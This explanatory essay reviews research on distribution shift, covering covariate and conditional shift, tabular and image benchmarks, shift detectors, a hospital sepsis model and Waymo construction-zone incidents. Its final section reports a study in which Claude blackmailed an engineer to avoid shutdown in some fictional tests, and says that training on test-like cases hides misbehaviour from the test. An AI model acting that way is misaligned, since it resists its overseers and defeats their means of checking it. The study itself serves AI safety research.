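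A vision-language model can also appear robust because it hardly uses the picture. On a harder test of reasoning, one of the smaller models, Qwen3-VL-4B, scored 31.5% with the pictures and about 24% without them. Damaging the pictures raised its score very slightly on average. Saxena and colleagues therefore report each loss as a share of what the model gains from having the picture. They also found that turning pictures upside down lowered scores on the perception test more than 39 of the 42 strongest corruptions did. Some of that loss may come from the test itself, because flipping a picture changes the correct answer to a question such as what is above the table, but the answer key stays the same.

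Their study includes no natural shifts. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) covers both synthetic and natural shifts for several vision-language models, including CLIP, which matches images with captions. SigLIP2, a newer model of the same type, was more accurate than CLIP on nearly all the difficult natural images. It was also the most robust at outlining objects, both on natural images and when the researchers added misleading text. A third model, BLIP2, was hardly affected by the added text but outlined objects poorly throughout, especially on difficult natural images.

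## How do real populations change, and can tunable shifts be matched to them?

Natural image shifts seldom change the labelling rule much, because people assign the label by looking at the picture. In records about people, the label can also depend on things nobody recorded, so two people of the same age and occupation can have very different incomes. If these unrecorded causes are more common in one place than another, the relationship between the recorded inputs and the label also differs between the two places. A Gaussian test that changes the input distribution but keeps the labelling rule fixed omits such differences, so its relevance to real populations depends on how often they occur and how much harm they do.

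### Dividing a loss of accuracy in two

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, divide a model's loss of accuracy into a part due to covariate shift and a part due to conditional shift. The difficulty is that one can compare the rules of two populations only at inputs that occur in both. The method therefore uses a third, "shared" distribution of inputs, with density

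s(x) ∝ p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)),

where p and q are the training and test densities. This is high only where both are high. The calculation then goes from training to test in three steps:

1. Change the training inputs to the shared inputs and keep the old rule (covariate shift).
2. Keep the shared inputs and switch to the new rule (conditional shift).
3. Change the shared inputs to the test inputs under the new rule (covariate shift).

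Suppose a model has an error of 10% on young people and 30% on old people in its training town, and 15% and 40% in a second town. The training town is 80% young and the second town is 20% young, so the overall error rises from 14% to 35%. The shared distribution is half young and half old. Changing the training town's age mix to the shared one raises the error from 14% to 20%. Switching to the second town's error rates raises it to 27.5%, and changing to the second town's age mix raises it to 35%. The two changes in age mix are covariate shift and account for 13.5 of the 21 points. The change in error rates is conditional shift and accounts for the other 7.5.

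The division is partly a convention, because it depends on which mix of ages is used to compare the two rules. Using the first town's mix would attribute 6 points to conditional shift, and using the second town's would attribute 9. Cai and colleagues report that other shared distributions led to much the same qualitative conclusions in their experiments.

In practice the densities are unknown, so researchers train a classifier to distinguish training inputs from test inputs and give the most weight to points it can't confidently assign to either set. This works less well for large shifts. When a standard Gaussian moves by (3, 0), the shared distribution along the first axis is centred at 1.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.65. The comparison of rules then depends on a narrow strip between the centres of the two Gaussians, and most test inputs lie outside it.

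In one example, Cai and colleagues used census data to predict whether a person has a job. A model trained in West Virginia was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland, and their method attributed much of the loss to conditional shift. They had created this shift by leaving out education, which affects employment and is higher in Maryland. When they put education back and retrained the model on West Virginia data, its accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

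The type of a shift depends on which variables the dataset includes. A difference in education is a covariate shift if education is one of the inputs, and a conditional shift if it isn't.

The same thing happens with Gaussian inputs. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are independent standard Gaussians, the label is the sign of x₁ + x₂, and the model receives only x₁. Its best prediction is the sign of x₁, which is right 75% of the time. If the hidden mean of x₂ rises by 1, the chance of a positive label at x₁ = 0 goes from 50% to 84%, and the model's accuracy falls to about 68%, even though the distribution of x₁ hasn't changed. Translating a hidden input is thus a simple way to build a tunable conditional shift, and it imitates a cause of such shifts that seems to be common in real data.

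Two further examples show why the division is useful. When Cai and colleagues trained a model only on people aged 25 or under, it was 66% accurate on the general population. The method attributed the loss mainly to inputs that were rare or absent in training, and training on more people of all ages raised accuracy to 73%. Another training set overrepresented young people but covered every age. The loss was again due to covariate shift, and reweighting the training data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%.

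The method can also show why a remedy fails. DANN, which trains a network so that training and test images produce similar internal features, did no better than ordinary training on satellite images from later years. It reduced the loss from covariate shift in those features, as intended, but the loss from conditional shift, which occurs when the same features go with different labels in the two populations, was much larger than in the ordinary network.

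### Which kind of shift does more harm in real tables?

*On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applied this division to census and traffic records from 169 pairs of populations, most of them pairs of American states. In 87.2% of the pairs where accuracy fell by more than 8 points, conditional shift accounted for over half of the loss.

(One sentence in the paper seems to put all 169 pairs in this group. That can't be right, because one of them lost only 6.4 points, and 87.2% of 169 isn't a whole number. The published percentages would fit 41 out of 47 pairs.)

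The table shows six of the real pairs and one constructed by sampling young and old Californians in different proportions. The last column shows how well a straight line relates accuracy on the training population to accuracy on the test population, across 22 methods with 200 settings each.

| Training → test population | Prediction | Accuracy lost (points) | Share due to conditional shift | Fit of the line (R²) |
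|---|---|---|---|---|
| California → Puerto Rico | Income above $50,000 | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Mississippi → Hawaii | Changed address | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| New York City → Bogotá | Taxi ride over 30 minutes | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Nebraska → Louisiana | Public health insurance | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| California → Oregon | Severe road accident | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| New York, 2010 → 2017 | Public health insurance | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
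| Younger → older Californians | Income above $50,000 | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

They picked these pairs to cover a range of shifts, so the table doesn't show how common each kind is. The table does suggest that the straight-line pattern Miller and colleagues found for photographs has limits. The line fits best in the two cases where covariate shift dominates, and one is artificial. In the natural data, covariate shift was prominent only when the population changed over time within one state.

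Liu and colleagues suspect that missing variables are the main cause. The income data contain only nine inputs, and none of them measures how well a person speaks English. Adding English proficiency cut the loss in Puerto Rico from 10.3 points to 2.1 but made no significant difference in South Dakota. A variable that improves a model in one place may therefore not help in another.

These percentages measure the harm to a particular model, the best-tuned version of XGBoost (which combines many decision trees), and not the size of the shifts. If the inputs change a great deal but the model still predicts as well as before, covariate shift gets a share of zero. The finding is therefore compatible with large covariate shifts in every pair.

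The August 2025 revision of *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) extended the same study to 8 data sets, 172 pairs, 45 methods and 90,000 combinations of method and settings. Conditional shift was still the most common, and methods designed for robustness did no better than ordinary ones. Many of the robust methods train a model for the worst distribution within a set around the training data. The choice of underlying model and its settings mattered more than the shape or size of that set.

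In the 2023 version, methods that combine many trees, such as the random forests that did so well in the Gaussian test, were competitive on the test population in six of the seven pairs above. But they lost at least as much accuracy as other methods. They probably did well after the shift because they had fitted the training population better.

All five data sets in the 2023 version concern economics or transport, and Liu and colleagues say medicine may be different. Researchers could test this on the 15 tasks in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, which include healthcare and finance.

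### Many small random changes

Experiments repeated at many sites give more hopeful results. *Beyond Reweighting* (Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler, 2024) analysed 680 studies from 65 sites, which tested 25 hypotheses from psychology and related fields. Each site ran the same experiment on its own participants and recorded characteristics such as age, gender and education. The researchers tested whether they could predict the result at one site using only its participants' characteristics and the full data from another site.

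Adjusting for these characteristics was not enough to account for the differences between sites, so covariate shift alone does not explain them. The adjusted intervals were meant to contain the second site's result 95% of the time but did so less often, and in some cases less often than intervals that ignored the shift.

Jin and colleagues then measured how strong each kind of shift was. For covariate shift, they divided the difference in each characteristic's mean by its standard deviation and took the root mean square over all the characteristics. Translating a standard Gaussian by (3, 0) would score √(9/2), or about 2.1, while scaling or rotating it about its centre would score zero. For conditional shift, they took the part of the outcome that the characteristics don't predict and divided the change in its mean by its standard deviation. On these scales, the conditional shift was usually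 smaller than the covariate shift.

Adjusting for the larger shift explains little of the difference because the characteristics often predict only a small part of the outcome. Suppose they explain 4% of its variance. In units of the outcome's standard deviation, the explained part then has a standard deviation of 0.2 and the unexplained part has one of 0.98. If both parts shift in the same direction by a tenth of their own standard deviation, the first moves the average outcome by 0.02 and the second moves it by 0.098. A perfect adjustment would therefore remove only about a sixth of the difference. This also resolves most of the apparent conflict with the census results, which measure the damage a shift does rather than its standardized size.

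They explain this with a model of many small random changes. The model divides all possible participants into small groups of equal probability, based on both recorded and unrecorded traits. At a new site, each group's probability is multiplied by its own random factor, and the results are rescaled to add up to 1. The random factors favour no particular direction, so every average, measured in standard deviations, shifts by a random amount of the same typical size, δ. The shifts in recorded traits can be used to estimate δ roughly, and so to guess how far the unrecorded traits have moved.

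Suppose there are 100 groups and the random factors have a standard deviation of half their mean. Then δ is 0.5/√100, or 0.05. If the inputs at the old site followed a standard Gaussian, each mean would typically move by 0.05, each variance by 0.07 and each covariance by 0.05. Such a shift combines a little translation, scaling and rotation in every direction at once with some conditional shift. It is easy to simulate, but it is very different from a test that moves one axis by three standard deviations and holds everything else fixed.

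Under the model, the conditional shift can sometimes exceed the covariate shift. With many recorded traits and no sampling noise, the covariate measure is close to δ, while the conditional measure is at most δ times the absolute value of a random draw from a standard Gaussian. That absolute value exceeds 1 about a third of the time. The conditional shift exceeds the covariate shift less often in experiments because part of the variation in the measured effect comes from assigning participants to treatments at random, which works the same way at every site.

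In the replication data, intervals built on the assumption that the covariate shift bounds the conditional shift achieved 95% coverage in most cases. They were also much narrower than intervals based on the worst possible conditional shift.

Jin and colleagues restrict the claim to settings like these, where researchers try to repeat a study exactly and deviate from it by accident. They would not apply it to a study of university students followed by one that recruits only middle-aged people. In one of the two projects, the organisers had invited laboratories where they expected the original finding to hold. The move from California to Puerto Rico fits the model poorly, because the main language changes for nearly everyone at once.

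### Real changes as translations, scalings and rotations

Some real changes resemble the transformations in a Gaussian test, but to match the test, the labels must also relate to the inputs in the same way. The cases in the table are simplified and assume that nothing else changes.

| Real change | Recorded inputs | Labelling rule | Closest Gaussian test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thermometer reads half a degree too high | Translation | Changes | Move labelled points |
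| A scale overstates every weight by 10% | Scaling | Changes | Move labelled points |
| A clinic's patients become older | Translation | Stays the same | Redraw the inputs |
| The correlation between two measurements reverses | Rotation, if their variances are equal | Stays the same | Redraw the inputs |
| A state offers public insurance to more people | No change | Changes | Keep the inputs and change the rule |
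| A new kind of object appears | A new cluster | Needs a new label | None of the three |

A miscalibrated sensor shifts the inputs, but this is not covariate shift, because the rule linking recorded temperature to disease shifts too. If a thermometer reads half a degree too high, a patient recorded at 38.0 degrees is really at 37.5 and has the disease risk that goes with 37.5. Subtracting half a degree from each reading corrects the problem completely, so reweighting the training data would be a mistake. An older group of patients can produce the same kind of translation in the inputs, but in that case the right correction can be to reweight the training data and leave the readings unchanged.

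The faulty scale also moves the mean, for example from 70 kilograms to 77.

Rotation alone can match a change in correlation only in special cases, because it doesn't change the variances along the principal axes. If two inputs each have a variance of 1 and their correlation rises from 0 to 0.6, the variances along the principal axes go from 1 and 1 to 1.6 and 0.4, so the distribution also has to be stretched. But a change from 0.6 to −0.6 is exactly a rotation by 90 degrees. Most real changes in correlation probably need both rotation and stretching.

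Under the insurance policy, people's ages and incomes stay the same but more of them have coverage, so transforming the inputs can't represent the change. As an example of new categories, Friedman and Chowers mention car models that didn't exist when a classifier was trained. Translating, scaling or rotating the old clouds can't add a label. A simulation would need an extra cloud, and a model trained only on the old labels would misclassify every point in it unless it could abstain.

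### Searching for the worst plausible shift

Some policies change the inputs and the rule together. Suppose a model predicts disease partly from whether a doctor ordered a laboratory test. The order is informative because doctors mostly test people who seem ill. If a hospital starts testing more freely, more patients have a test on record, and having one is weaker evidence that a patient is ill.

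Thams and colleagues use this example to explain parametric robustness sets, a method that adds an adjustable parameter to a real mechanism and then searches for the parameter's most harmful value. In their simulated clinic, half of the patients are sick, and doctors test 73% of the sick and 27% of the healthy. The method has four steps.

The researcher chooses what may change and has to model only that part. Here, the probability that a patient is tested, given that they are sick or healthy, may change, while the share of sick patients and the distribution of test results in each group stay fixed.

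A shift in testing rates can be tuned by adding a parameter, δ, to the log-odds ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that a doctor tests a patient. At δ = 0 the clinic is unchanged. At δ = 2, doctors test 95% of the sick and 73% of the healthy, and at δ = −2 they test 27% and 5%. Because δ determines testing rates, real records can be used to set its range. If another hospital tests 40% of its healthy patients, for example, δ is about 0.6 for that group. With a second parameter, the rates for sick and healthy patients can change separately.

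**Approximate the loss.** For small shifts, the average loss is close to a quadratic:

L(δ) ≈ L(0) + gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ.

The vector g and the matrix H come from the training data alone. Translation of a Gaussian input is a special case. If age A has mean μ and standard deviation σ, and its mean moves by δ standard deviations, then g = cov(loss, A)/σ and H = cov(loss, (A − μ)²)/σ². So g is positive if the model does worse on older patients, and H is positive if it does worse on patients whose age is far from the mean.

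The search for the worst δ covers every δ up to a chosen length λ. Maximizing a quadratic that curves up in some directions and down in others is often hard, but efficient algorithms can do it when the only constraint is a limit on the length of δ.

We can check the last two steps on the linear model discussed earlier, whose weights were wrong by (0.1, 0.3). For a translation t of a standard Gaussian, the quadratic 0.10 + (0.1t₁ + 0.3t₂)² exactly equals the extra error. The worst translation of length 3 is about (0.95, 2.85), which raises the extra error from 0.10 to 1.00, compared with 0.91 for a translation by (0, 3).

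In the simulated clinic, testing slightly more patients improved the model's predictions a little, but testing far more made them worse. Reducing testing did more damage than an equal increase, measured in log-odds. Without a limit on δ, the testing rates for sick and healthy patients can move freely, and the worst case is a clinic that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones. An alternative method, which searches for the worst-affected fraction of patients instead of varying a parameter, produces this absurd policy whenever the fraction is below 27%.

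The search took a hundredth of a second on the computer-generated faces, compared with about two seconds for a search based on importance weighting, and it found the more damaging shift in 96 of 100 simulations. The average loss of accuracy rose from 3.8 points at λ = 2 to 23 points at λ = 8. The method does not determine which value of λ is realistic, so that has to be estimated from records of how much the mechanism has varied in the past or between places.

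The variables being shifted must also be in the data. With the faces, the method could change how often each attribute occurred, but not how a face with given attributes looked in a photograph. This restriction is serious if missing variables cause most of the harm in real tables. A researcher can partly get around it by letting the labelling rule change, but must then guess for which people it changes and by how much. Thams and colleagues warn that if the chosen shifts leave out an important real change, the worst case will look better than it should.

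### Images, simulators and recorded traffic

Four newer benchmarks build adjustable shifts into more realistic data, but none sets the size of its shift from a measured difference between two real populations.

*Control+Shift* is closest to the Gaussian tests. Many image generators turn a list of random numbers from a standard Gaussian into a picture. Friedman and Chowers keep the generator fixed and change the distribution of those numbers. In one version, the training images come from half of a sphere in the space of random numbers, and the test images come from a rotated copy of that half. In another, they widen the Gaussian.

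The size of the rotation is easy to measure. When a half-sphere turns by an angle θ, a fraction θ/π of it moves outside its old position, so a 45-degree turn puts a quarter of the test images outside the original half-sphere. Classifiers became steadily less accurate as the shifts grew, although the images looked much the same to people. Randomly changing the training images helped, but accuracy still fell by around 10%.

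Widening the Gaussian seemed to have the strongest effect, possibly because of the high dimension. Each of the smaller images is generated from 3,072 random numbers. With that many dimensions, increasing every standard deviation by just 5% gives a Kullback–Leibler divergence of about 7.6 nats, compared with 4.5 for a translation by three standard deviations. The generated data look like photographs, unlike plain Gaussian inputs, but the shift parameters no longer have a meaning outside the generator, since nobody can say what real-world change corresponds to a 45-degree rotation.

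Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) built *CNS-Bench*, which tests classifiers on named image changes of adjustable strength. For each kind of object, they trained small add-ons to an image generator that gradually add snow, fog, a cartoon style or one of 11 other changes. They tested more than 40 classifiers at five strengths and found that the ranking of models could change with the strength. As pictures became more like paintings, a standard image transformer went from better than its rivals to worse, which a benchmark with only one level of painting style would have missed.

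Adjustable shifts with names, such as snow, are easier to interpret but less pure, because a generator that adds snow may change other things too. Dünkel and colleagues compared their generated weather with real photographs. On the generated images, a classifier stayed at about 95% accuracy up to a strength of 1.5 and began to fail at 2.0. Even at 3.0 it did better than on the real photographs, so no setting reproduced the real loss of accuracy. They attribute the gap to other problems in the real photographs, such as image quality and size, but it could also mean that the generated weather is too easy.

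Simulators of physical processes have adjustable parameters in physical units. *SIMSHIFT* (Setinek, Galletti and colleagues, 2026) studies neural networks that learn to imitate slow engineering simulations of hot rolling, sheet-metal forming, electric motors and heatsinks. The training and test sets cover different ranges of a physical parameter. The simulator uses the same equations to calculate the correct answer for every input, so the change is a covariate shift by construction, as in a Gaussian test with redrawn inputs.

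Methods that adapt a network to the new range reduced its average error on all four problems, but no single method was best on every problem. Even after adaptation, the best network for hot rolling had an error of 0.199 on the new range, about ten times its error of 0.020 on the old one. For electric motors, the best network had nearly the same error on both ranges (0.043 and 0.044). Both shifts were labelled "medium", so these labels are not comparable between problems, as is also the case for image damage. This approach gives no information about how real steel differs from simulated steel, and it covers only processes in a steady state.

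The most realistic of the four, *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026), starts with only recorded traffic, about 45,000 scenes from Waymo's cars, and divides them into training and test sets in different ways. The task is to predict where road users will go next. One division keeps the scenes with the greatest safety relevance for the test, and another keeps unusual road layouts. A third keeps the scenes where the most road users are irrelevant and then deletes the irrelevant ones, so its test scenes are no longer quite real.

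When the data were divided at random, errors on the test set were on average less than 1% higher than on held-back scenes like those in training. Under the three shifts, the average error in the predicted final position was 11%, 13% and 21% higher. The safety division caused the smallest increase in this error but the largest increase in predicted collisions, 26%.

Re-dividing real data keeps it realistic but gives researchers much less control over the shift. They can hold back only scenes that someone recorded, and a scene with a high safety score differs from others in many ways at once. The labelling rule may also change. If the safety score depends on what happened later in the scene, choosing scenes by that score also selects for certain outcomes, so the same opening seconds will lead to different endings in the two sets.

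Navarro and colleagues scored each model on its accuracy and on how well it kept that accuracy under a shift, and the two rankings were almost opposite. A deliberately crude model that saw only the car's own past path was the least accurate and the most stable. Under the safety shift, its error rose by just 3%, from 10.96 to 11.29 metres. The error of Wayformer, the most accurate model overall, rose by 11%, but only from 2.11 to 2.36 metres.

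## What can a synthetic result say about a deployed system, and what must be added?

Adjustable benchmarks don't yet match the changes measured in real populations, so a good score on one doesn't predict how a system will perform in use. Even without that match, a synthetic benchmark can refute a claim that is supposed to hold everywhere, and it can show how reliable a measuring instrument is.

### Refuting a general claim

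Some training methods use data from several environments, such as different hospitals or years, and look for relationships that hold in all of them. The hope is that these relationships reflect causes and will therefore hold in a new environment. Aubin, Słowik and colleagues (2021), in *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery*, tested such methods on six small problems, called unit tests after the short tests that programmers run on single pieces of code.

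Each problem in its standard form has ten inputs, five with a stable relationship to the label and five with a misleading one. Aubin and colleagues shuffle the misleading inputs between examples in the test data, so only a model that ignores them can do well.

In the first problem, five inputs cause the number to be predicted, and the other five are its effects. The amount of noise differs between environments, which changes how well the effects predict the number. The second problem imitates photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand. The background matches the animal in 95% to 99% of the training examples. The animal inputs determine the label completely, but they are a hundred times smaller than the background inputs, so a model needs very large weights to use them. The third problem has two Gaussian clouds in each environment. The stable inputs separate the clouds by the same short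 distance everywhere, while the misleading inputs separate them more widely but in a different direction each time. The other three problems are copies of these in which a random rotation mixes all ten inputs.

The methods trained on 10,000 examples from each of three environments. IRMv1 looks for features for which the same classifier is best in every environment. ANDMask changes a weight only when its gradient has the same sign in most environments, and IGA penalises differences between the environments' gradients. The "oracle" trained on data whose misleading inputs were already shuffled. The table averages the published errors over the three environments.

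| Problem | Ordinary training | IRMv1 | ANDMask | IGA | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Causes and effects (squared error) | 13.4 | 11.2 | 10.6 | 17.5 | 10.4 |
| 1, rotated | 13.3 | 11.1 | 11.2 | 17.7 | 10.5 |
| 2. Cows and camels | 42% | 45% | 44% | 45% | 0% |
| 2, rotated | 45% | 45% | 45% | 45% | 0% |
| 3. Small stable gap | 48% | 49% | 34% | 47% | 0% |
| 3, rotated | 48% | 49% | 47% | 48% | 0% |

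Only IRMv1 and ANDMask came close to the oracle, and only on the first problem and its rotated copy. On cows and camels, a classifier that used only the background would have error rates of 43%, 50% and 42% in the three environments. IRMv1 had exactly these error rates, so it had probably learned only the background.

A method that finds stable causes in general should find them among ten inputs with 30,000 examples. These failures therefore refute the general claim, and it doesn't matter that no real data set looks like this. They don't refute narrower claims. In the third problem, three environments are too few for any method that relies only on stability. With five misleading inputs, one can always find weights v that satisfy v·μ = 1 for the three class centres μ, so a combination of misleading inputs looks perfectly stable in training. With six environments such weights no longer exist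 in general, and Aubin and colleagues found that IRMv1 and ANDMask then came close to the best possible error. (ANDMask still failed on the rotated copy.)

Developers can also object that a problem violates their method's assumptions. *When is invariance useful in an Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem?* (2020), from the developers of IGA, omits the first problem and its copy because the noise around the stable relationship varies between environments. *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (2022) reports results on the third problem but adds variants that satisfy its own assumptions. Both objections are legitimate, but each narrows the claim, and a user has to check whether the extra assumptions hold in real data.

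*A call for better unit testing for invariant risk minimisation* (Xiao and Madhyastha, 2021) found that IRMv1 can be unstable under small changes to the best solution and generalise worse than ordinary training. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) used a small counterexample to show that methods such as DANN can fail on the test data even when the features match and the training error is low.

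### Calibrating an alarm

A shift detector compares new inputs with old ones and raises an alarm if they differ too much. Synthetic shifts provide the known changes needed to measure how often it detects a real one.

With Gaussian inputs, a formula gives part of the calibration. A simple comparison of means needs about 15.7/δ² points in each sample to detect a translation of one input by δ standard deviations 80% of the time, with false alarms 5% of the time. A translation of 3 standard deviations therefore requires two points per sample, while a translation of 0.1 requires about 1,570.

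There is no such formula for images. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) altered images from CIFAR-10 and from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and counted how often various detectors raised an alarm. The best detector overall used the probabilities that an image classifier assigns to each of ten classes for each image. It compares the old and new distributions of each probability separately, and raises an alarm if any of the ten differences is too large to be chance. The table shows how often it did so. Each figure combines tests in which 10%, 50% or all of the images (or of one class, in the last row) were affected.

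| Change | 100 new images | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate by up to 10°, move by 5%, enlarge by 10% | 30% | 70% | 93% |
| Rotate by up to 40°, move by 20%, enlarge by 20% | 67% | 90% | 100% |
| Rotate by up to 90°, move by 40%, enlarge by 40% | 70% | 97% | 100% |
| Weak Gaussian noise | 3% | 10% | 10% |
| Medium Gaussian noise | 13% | 23% | 37% |
| Strong Gaussian noise | 63% | 87% | 100% |
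| Remove images of one class | 7% | 40% | 70% |

Each rate appears to come from 30 runs, so a measured 70% is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 50% to 85%. The rates also apply to only two datasets of small images, so a hospital would need to repeat the test by inserting known changes into its own records. This is a good use of synthetic shifts because only the change has to be artificial.

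An alarm from a shift detector doesn't mean that the model has become less accurate. Rabanser and colleagues split photographs of 100 objects by viewing angle, using one half of the circle for training and the other for testing. The detectors detected the difference, but the classifier's accuracy didn't fall. The detectors even raised an alarm on MNIST's own training and test sets, where the training sixes lean slightly further to the right. To tell harmful shifts from harmless ones, the researchers looked up the true labels of the new images that seemed most unlike the old ones. They needed labels for only a hundredth to a thousandth of the images to get a good approximation of the accuracy, but a detector that uses only inputs can't replace those labels.

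### Two worlds with the same inputs

Suppose a model predicts a positive label whenever x₁ is above zero, and its inputs follow N(0, I) both in training and in use. In world A, all its predictions in use are correct. In world B, every label in use is reversed, so all its predictions are wrong. The inputs have the same distribution in both worlds, and so do the model's predictions and confidence, because both are calculated from the inputs. A detector that uses only these can't tell the two worlds apart, however much data it receives.

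Assuming that the labelling rule never changes would exclude the conditional shift in world B, but *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proved that this assumption isn't enough. A Gaussian version of the argument needs only a large translation. Let the training inputs follow N(0, I), the inputs in use follow N((10, 0), I), and the training labels be positive when x₂ is above zero. Now suppose this rule holds everywhere in world A but is reversed beyond x₁ = 5 in world B. Each world's rule is the same in training and in use, so the shift is a pure covariate shift in both. With 20,000 training points, there is less than a 1% chance that any lie beyond x₁ = 5 and could reveal the difference.

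No algorithm can avoid this. Any label it gives to an input beyond x₁ = 5 is right in one world and wrong in the other, so its error rates in the two worlds add up to almost exactly 100%. In at least one world, it therefore does about as badly as guessing, or worse.

Ben-David and colleagues also show that a classifier can fail in deployment even when the inputs there are similar to the training inputs. In their example, the training points lie at odd positions along a line and are all labelled negative, while the deployment points lie at the even positions between them and are all labelled positive. The correct label at each position never changes, and any interval holds nearly the same share of both sets. But a threshold that classifies the training points perfectly is wrong on nearly every deployment point.

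Real labelling rules seldom flip between neighbouring points, so these are worst cases and not predictions. Their value is in showing which assumption does the work. An earlier result that Ben-David and colleagues cite gives the bound

error in use ≤ training error + d + λ,

where d measures how different the inputs are, and λ is the smallest total error, training plus use, that any one classifier of the chosen type can achieve. Unlabelled data are enough to estimate d. Estimating λ takes labels from use, and those are exactly what is missing when a model is first deployed.

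The choice of remedy has the same difficulty. Suppose training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with positive labels up to 0.85, negative labels from there to 0.95, and positive labels again above that. The model is a single cut-off with positive predictions below it, and all inputs in deployment lie above 0.95. Ordinary training puts the cut-off at 0.85, so the model predicts negative for every deployment input. Importance weighting moves the cut-off to 1, so it predicts positive for all of them. Weighting therefore cuts the deployment error from 100% to zero if the labels there match those in training, but raises it from zero to 100% if the deployment labels are all negative. Nothing in the training data or the unlabelled deployment inputs indicates which case applies.

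A synthetic result can still support conclusions about a deployed system, because assumptions about the rule can be reasonable. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, show that even under very strong assumptions, the number of examples needed can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows. But they also describe settings in which unlabelled data from deployment provably help.

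A Gaussian test with redrawn inputs has its labelling rule built in, so it can't show whether that rule holds in the deployed system. This matters because conditional shift, a change in how labels depend on inputs, caused most of the large losses in the census and traffic data.

A few labels can close much of this gap. In the earlier example of labelled points rotated by 45 degrees, no number of unlabelled inputs would reveal the loss of accuracy, but a sample of 20 labelled inputs would have a 99.7% chance of containing at least one error.

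### A sepsis alarm in hospitals

Hundreds of American hospitals use a program from the software company Epic Systems to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without, which is 0.5 for random guessing. They found an AUC of 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The program raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis.

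The main explanation for this apparent failure on a new population was a difference in how sepsis was labeled. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified cases from billing records and dated each one from the moment a clinician intervened. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to the official ones and ignored scores from after a clinician had intervened. One of them, Karandeep Singh, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides differed over what counts as sepsis and when it begins. Changing the inputs of a simulated hospital could not have exposed this problem, because the simulation would have used the same definition as the model.

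A single outside validation is not enough either, because the result varied greatly between hospitals. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combines three studies and finds an average AUC of 0.65, with chance explaining almost none of the variation between results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests with AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

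In 2022 Epic released a second version, which hospitals can adjust using their own past records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports its performance across 227,091 patient visits at four health systems, all of which had made this adjustment. The AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, in line with Epic's own figures and better than the first version at every site.

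Even so, an alert threshold that worked at one site would not have worked at another. To catch 60% of the sepsis cases, the threshold had to be 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. At 37, the Michigan hospital would have caught fewer than 60%, but its AUC would have been the same because AUC doesn't depend on the threshold. The model also did better where more patients already had sepsis on arrival. Cases that begin in hospital are harder to predict, so the mix of patients probably explains part of the variation between sites.

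### Robotaxis at a construction closure

In November 2026, three driverless Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco. Another appeared to try to get around highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. California then barred Waymo from its freeways (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*, 2026). Waymo emphasised that the incidents at the closure caused no injuries or collisions (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026).

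The problem was already known. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026) describes more than a dozen incidents since early April in which cars drove past ramp closure signs or into closed lanes. Waymo restricted its freeway driving and recalled nearly 3,900 cars to change their software. According to the recall report published by the federal road-safety agency, NHTSA (2026), some of the incidents happened because the software failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The November incidents came after these corrections. It isn't public whether they had the same cause, but correcting the known cases had not made the cars safe around construction zones in general.

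Waymo's overall safety record is very good. By the company's count, its cars were involved in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over 271 million miles, a reduction of 82%, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). An independent study found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo's cars, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

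These figures are compatible with the ban. Waymo's numbers imply about 1,026 injury crashes for human drivers and 185 for its own cars. Even if 20 more of its cars had entered construction zones and every one had caused an injury crash, the reduction would still have been 80%. A rare condition, however dangerous, barely changes an average over hundreds of millions of miles. Regulators were asking about construction zones, and the company's figures only measure the average.

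### Training on cases like the test

A similar problem arises when developers train language models on situations that resemble a test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes tests that put Anthropic's model Claude in fictional dilemmas where it could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these cases. The researchers generated thousands of similar dilemmas and trained the model on responses that resisted the temptation, which lowered the rate to 15%. Training on responses that also explained the ethical reasons lowered it to about 3%, and using a larger set of these responses lowered it to about 1%.

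The improvement didn't extend to separate automated audits of the model's behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes a test worse at revealing misbehaviour but does little to reduce misbehaviour elsewhere. Image models trained on distortions similar to those in the test had shown the same weakness.

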